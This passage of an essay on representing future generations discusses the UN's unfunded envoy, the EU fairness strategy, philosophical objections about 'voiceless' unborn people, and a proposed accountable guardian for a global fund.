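Walker has also called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales (Future Generations Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*), but cannot order one. A Welsh-style guardian for a global fund could warn publicly that spending was too high, but the fund's board could still spend the money.

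### The envoy nobody has appointed

In September 2024 world leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at the United Nations. It was the first agreement between governments to formally recognise the interests of people not yet born, but it is not binding. Governments also "took note" of a plan for a Special Envoy to speak for those people inside the UN.

In June 2025, the UN's budget committee declined to pay for the envoy, according to *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026). The UN's tracking page for this promise, *Paragraph 32(a)*, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and a shortage of money. Even a network of staff in UN agencies, due to be running by the end of June 2026, was still listed as "in progress" on the tracker's *Paragraph 31* page. Governments will review the whole declaration in 2028.

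The European Commission has moved faster, adopting a strategy on fairness between generations in March 2026. The strategy has a responsible commissioner, an index of inequality between age groups and a progress report due in early 2028. Much of it concerns young people already alive, including a check on how major policies affect them. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, sympathises with these efforts but calls the UN's progress "decidedly mixed".

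The UN's experience is the closest guide to how a guardian at a global fund would fare, and it is discouraging because governments agreed on the principle but then would not pay for one official.

### Who checks the guardian?

The philosopher Axel Gosseries calls people not yet born "voiceless" and "toothless", as Jamison (2026) explains in *Acting on the Voicelessness Challenge to Democratic Deliberation*. They cannot say what they want, and they cannot appoint, dismiss or punish anyone who claims to speak for them. Gosseries concludes that policy towards them is neither legitimate nor illegitimate, because the idea of democratic legitimacy does not apply.

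It is easy to attribute views to people not yet born, because they cannot contradict anyone. Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), the Welsh commissioner's report, opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", an imagined ten-year-old in 2050 who thanks today's Wales for being bold. With trillions of dollars at stake, others would use imagined future people less innocently, to support their own positions. An AI company could argue that strict safety rules would deprive future people of dividends, while a campaigner could argue that future people would want those rules above all.

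Jamison replies that somebody always decides for people who cannot speak, and that leaving them out is also a decision. For long-term global questions, Jamison would rely on neutral specialists such as forecasters, historians and economists, but thinks parents are better suited to decisions about their own children. Jamison concedes that the specialists may disagree and have interests of their own. Stern and Nordhaus, both leading economists, show how far specialists can disagree, since their numbers lead to opposite recommendations.

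A better reply, at least for a fund, is to give the guardian the narrow job of calculating whether each person in 2100 will inherit as large a share of the fund as people have today. Nobody knows what people in 2100 will value, and Jamison warns that a guardian may impose present values on them. But money is useful for almost any purpose, so the guardian can do this calculation without guessing anyone's opinions. Outsiders could check the calculation and, after ten years, compare the guardian's forecasts with what happened.

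Young people could provide some of the missing accountability. Someone who is 20 now will be 70 in 2076. A panel of people under 30, chosen by lot from many countries, could appoint the guardian and dismiss one who performed badly. Their interests differ from those of people born in 2100, but less than a finance minister's do.

The guardian would need more power than Wales's commissioner but probably less than a veto, given what happened in Israel and Hungary. For example, if the board wanted to spend above the limit, the guardian could make it wait a year and vote again, except in emergencies such as a pandemic. The guardian should also have to report when the limit is too low, because people in 2076 can spend the surplus if a fund saves too much, but that will not help a child who died in 2027 because there was no clinic.

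The charter would also have to guarantee the post and its budget. Israel's parliament ended its guardian's role by leaving the job empty, and the UN's budget committee blocked a similar post before it began. A budget of 0.01% of a $250 billion annual payout would give the guardian $25 million a year.
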